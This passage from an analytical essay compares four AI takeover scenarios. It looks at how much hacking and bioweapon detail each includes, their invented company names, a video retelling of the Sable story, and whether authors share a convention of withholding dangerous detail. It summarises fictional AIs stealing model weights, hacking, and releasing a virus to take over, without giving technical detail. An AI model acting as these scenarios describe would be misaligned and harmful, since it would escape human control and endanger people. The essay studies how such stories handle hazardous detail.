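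There are some reasons to give more detail about hacking than about biology, so equal scores wouldn't necessarily be better. An author who accepted those reasons would describe the hacking in at least as much detail as the weapon. *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario fit that pattern, but Clymer's scenario and the Sable story don't. Two out of four is weak evidence that authors treat biology as the more sensitive subject.

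The plots explain the differences in detail at least as well. The plot of *AI 2027* needs some figures for the theft, and Sable's story needs some symptoms for the virus but only needs the hacking to succeed. Clymer's story is harder to explain this way because its laboratory passage gives more detail than the plot seems to require.

### Do the scenarios agree with each other?

They agree most about company names. All four authors or teams invented the AI developers in their stories, and they kept real countries.

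The four scenarios also all lack a disclaimer that covers harmful detail, and none records a hazard review in its credits. These shared omissions are weaker evidence of a common practice than the invented company names in all four, because an author can leave something out without thinking about it but has to decide to invent a company.

Weapons come next, with three of the four scenarios at level 2 if the Sable virus keeps that score. Of the two scored subjects, hacking shows less agreement. Its scores run from 1 to 4, and only Clymer and Veld might match.

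All four scenarios have some kind of disclaimer, and every disclaimer except Clymer's covers the date or timing, although the same organisation published two of those three scenarios. Clymer's story, *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario first appeared on websites that the authors or their collaborators controlled, and only the Sable story went through a commercial publisher. The Sable story has the lowest hacking score, but one book can't show whether an editor affected the score. None of the four first appeared on a moderated forum, although Veld's scenario is also on LessWrong.

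### Did practice change between 2019 and 2026?

In order of publication, the weapon scores are 4, 2, 2 and 2. The apparent move towards caution depends entirely on Clymer having published first. In a random order, the most detailed of the four scenarios would come first a quarter of the time. joec's story from October 2026 could make the decline look steeper, but only because of where it starts.

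The works from before 2025 are hard to score on the same columns. Christiano's 2019 essay and Karnofsky's 2022 essay make general arguments and don't follow a particular company or depend on a particular weapon. Gwern Branwen's 2022 story has an invented company, MoogleBook. Counting that story, all five takeover stories with a central AI company use an invented name, so there is no sign that this practice has changed. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario used real names, but it ended before any takeover.

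The clearest change is from essays to scenarios. The two earlier essays could make their case without describing an attack, while all four scenarios in the table include a biological weapon. Authors now face decisions about dangerous detail that Christiano could avoid, so it is hard to say whether they have become more or less careful.

### What four hand-picked works can show

Clymer's laboratory is a single example, but it is enough to show that not every author stops at level 2.

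Establishing what is usual takes far more than four scenarios. Suppose that only 47% of all takeover scenarios used invented companies. The chance that four picked at random all used them would still be about 5%, because 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. So even if all four did, we couldn't confidently rule out that most scenarios use real names.

These four aren't a random sample either, since they are well known and several of their authors talk to each other. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo and Larsen, and Veld took OpenBrain from *AI 2027*. If those three scenarios count as one independent choice and the Sable story as another, the equivalent figure falls from 47% to about 22%, because 0.22² is also roughly 0.05. Even treating the Sable story as independent is generous, because Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, previously did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the AI Futures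 Project, and Yudkowsky and Soares both work there.

### Retelling the Sable story

If scenario authors share a rule about dangerous detail, people who retell their stories might follow it too. The Sable story offers a partial test, because AI in Context, a channel run by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, retold it in a video in March 2026 and published a list of changes. The team's post about the video, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), calls it "our spin on that scenario".

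Retellings matter partly because they can reach a large audience. The channel's earlier video about *AI 2027* had passed 10 million views when 80,000 Hours announced the Sable video on the EA Forum, and many of those viewers have probably never read the original.

AI in Context lists eight changes to the Sable story. It gives simplicity as a reason for seven of them and similarity to current AI systems as a reason for six; five have both reasons. It doesn't give danger as a reason for any of them.

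Most of the eight entries concern how Sable thinks. In the video, for example, it reasons more like current language models and runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. The entry most closely related to the weapon covers the book's other versions of Sable, including one that specialises in biomedicine. The team changed this part for simplicity. It also gives the several waves of the book's pandemic as an example of a plot point it simplified or removed. Both changes would tend to reduce the detail around the weapon, but the team did not describe either as a precaution.

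The list doesn't mention danger, but the team may still have cut details for being dangerous. It describes the entries as "some of the key changes" and says that most of its changes had one of the two reasons, so some changes may be unlisted or have had other reasons. Listing a dangerous cut would also have shown readers exactly what the team had removed, because each entry quotes the original passage, usually with a page number.

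The list also doesn't compare the two versions of the virus, so it can't show whether the video goes above or below the book's level 2. A viewer commenting under the announcement complained that the video "just introduced the virus" and asked why it stopped at 10%. This sounds like level 2 or lower, but one comment is too little to support a score or settle the comparison with the book.

An audience that finds a weapon confusing doesn't always need more technical detail. In the book, 10% of the world's population has died six months after the outbreak, according to SuperSummary's study guide. Sable wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save, because it still needs people to keep its machines running. The viewer had missed this motive, and the team could have explained it in a sentence without adding any biology.

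Updating a story to resemble current technology is harmless for the parts about how Sable thinks, but it could be riskier for the virus, because it would mean replacing invented details with real ones.

A retelling can also lead people to details it leaves out. The video's landing page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to the book's online resources. The book's website includes a technology list in which Yudkowsky and Soares name a poison, so an interested viewer can probably find the list in a few clicks. The team could have linked to particular pages instead, though this would make little practical difference for a famous poison.

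The video's makers had good opportunities to learn of any rule about dangerous detail. The host interviewed Soares for five hours, and the credits thank Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Alex Lawsen for technical advice. The announcement mentions neither such a rule nor a hazard review.

### Convention or coincidence?

The sociologist Max Weber used the example of people in a street putting up their umbrellas at about the same time when it starts to rain to show that people can behave alike without responding to each other. British drivers, by contrast, keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, and everyone knows that everyone expects it. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis made such mutual expectations central to his definition of a convention.

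An author has more reason to withhold a dangerous detail when other authors do the same, because withholding it achieves less if somebody else publishes it. But the reasons authors give for keeping passages short or simple don't depend on what other authors do. Kokotajlo mentioned the word count, and Veld chose the peaceful version of his ending largely because it was easier to model. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario".

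The response to Clymer's story also counts against a convention about weapons. If authors had agreed to stay at level 2, his level 4 laboratory would have been an obvious breach, but the AI Futures Project lists the story among works good enough to have earned one of its prizes. Someone may have objected in private, but public praise would be unlikely if the story had broken a shared rule. The other three scenarios more likely have similar weapon scores because none of their authors is known as a biologist and all of them were writing for general readers.

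Invented company names are a better candidate for a custom. One of Veld's readers suggested naming the real companies in future scenarios and added, "Perhaps it seems gauche to do this". "Gauche" implies bad manners, so this reader apparently saw the invented names as a custom. One comment doesn't show that the authors see it that way, but there is no similar comment about weapons.

Scenarios may also be similar because one copied another, which is easy to mistake for a convention. Veld reuses OpenBrain and jokes that he "stole" the idea of Consensus-1, the AI that enforces a treaty between the other AIs. He tried two other endings, found problems with both, and was surprised by how closely the final version resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He doesn't know whether this reflects his own lack of imagination or something real about the situation. Since Veld can't tell why his own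 plot resembles another, outsiders should be cautious about explaining why four sets of authors made similar choices.

Better evidence would have to come from the authors. A researcher could interview them separately, before they could compare answers, and ask what they expect other authors to do and whether they would change their own practice if the others changed theirs. If they were following a convention, their answers would match and each author's choices would depend on what the others did. Early drafts would also help, especially if an author removed a real company's name or a detail about a weapon after hearing that others left such things out. Scenarios by people with no connection to this group would help too. If those people also invented companies and stopped at level 2, shared circumstances would be a simpler explanation than a convention.

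Reactions to a scenario that names a real company could also help show whether inventing one is a convention. If the next widely read scenario had Google or Anthropic lose control of its AI, and other scenario authors objected to the use of any real name, that would suggest a convention. If they only disputed the accuracy of the portrayal, that would suggest that each of them had invented a company for their own reasons.
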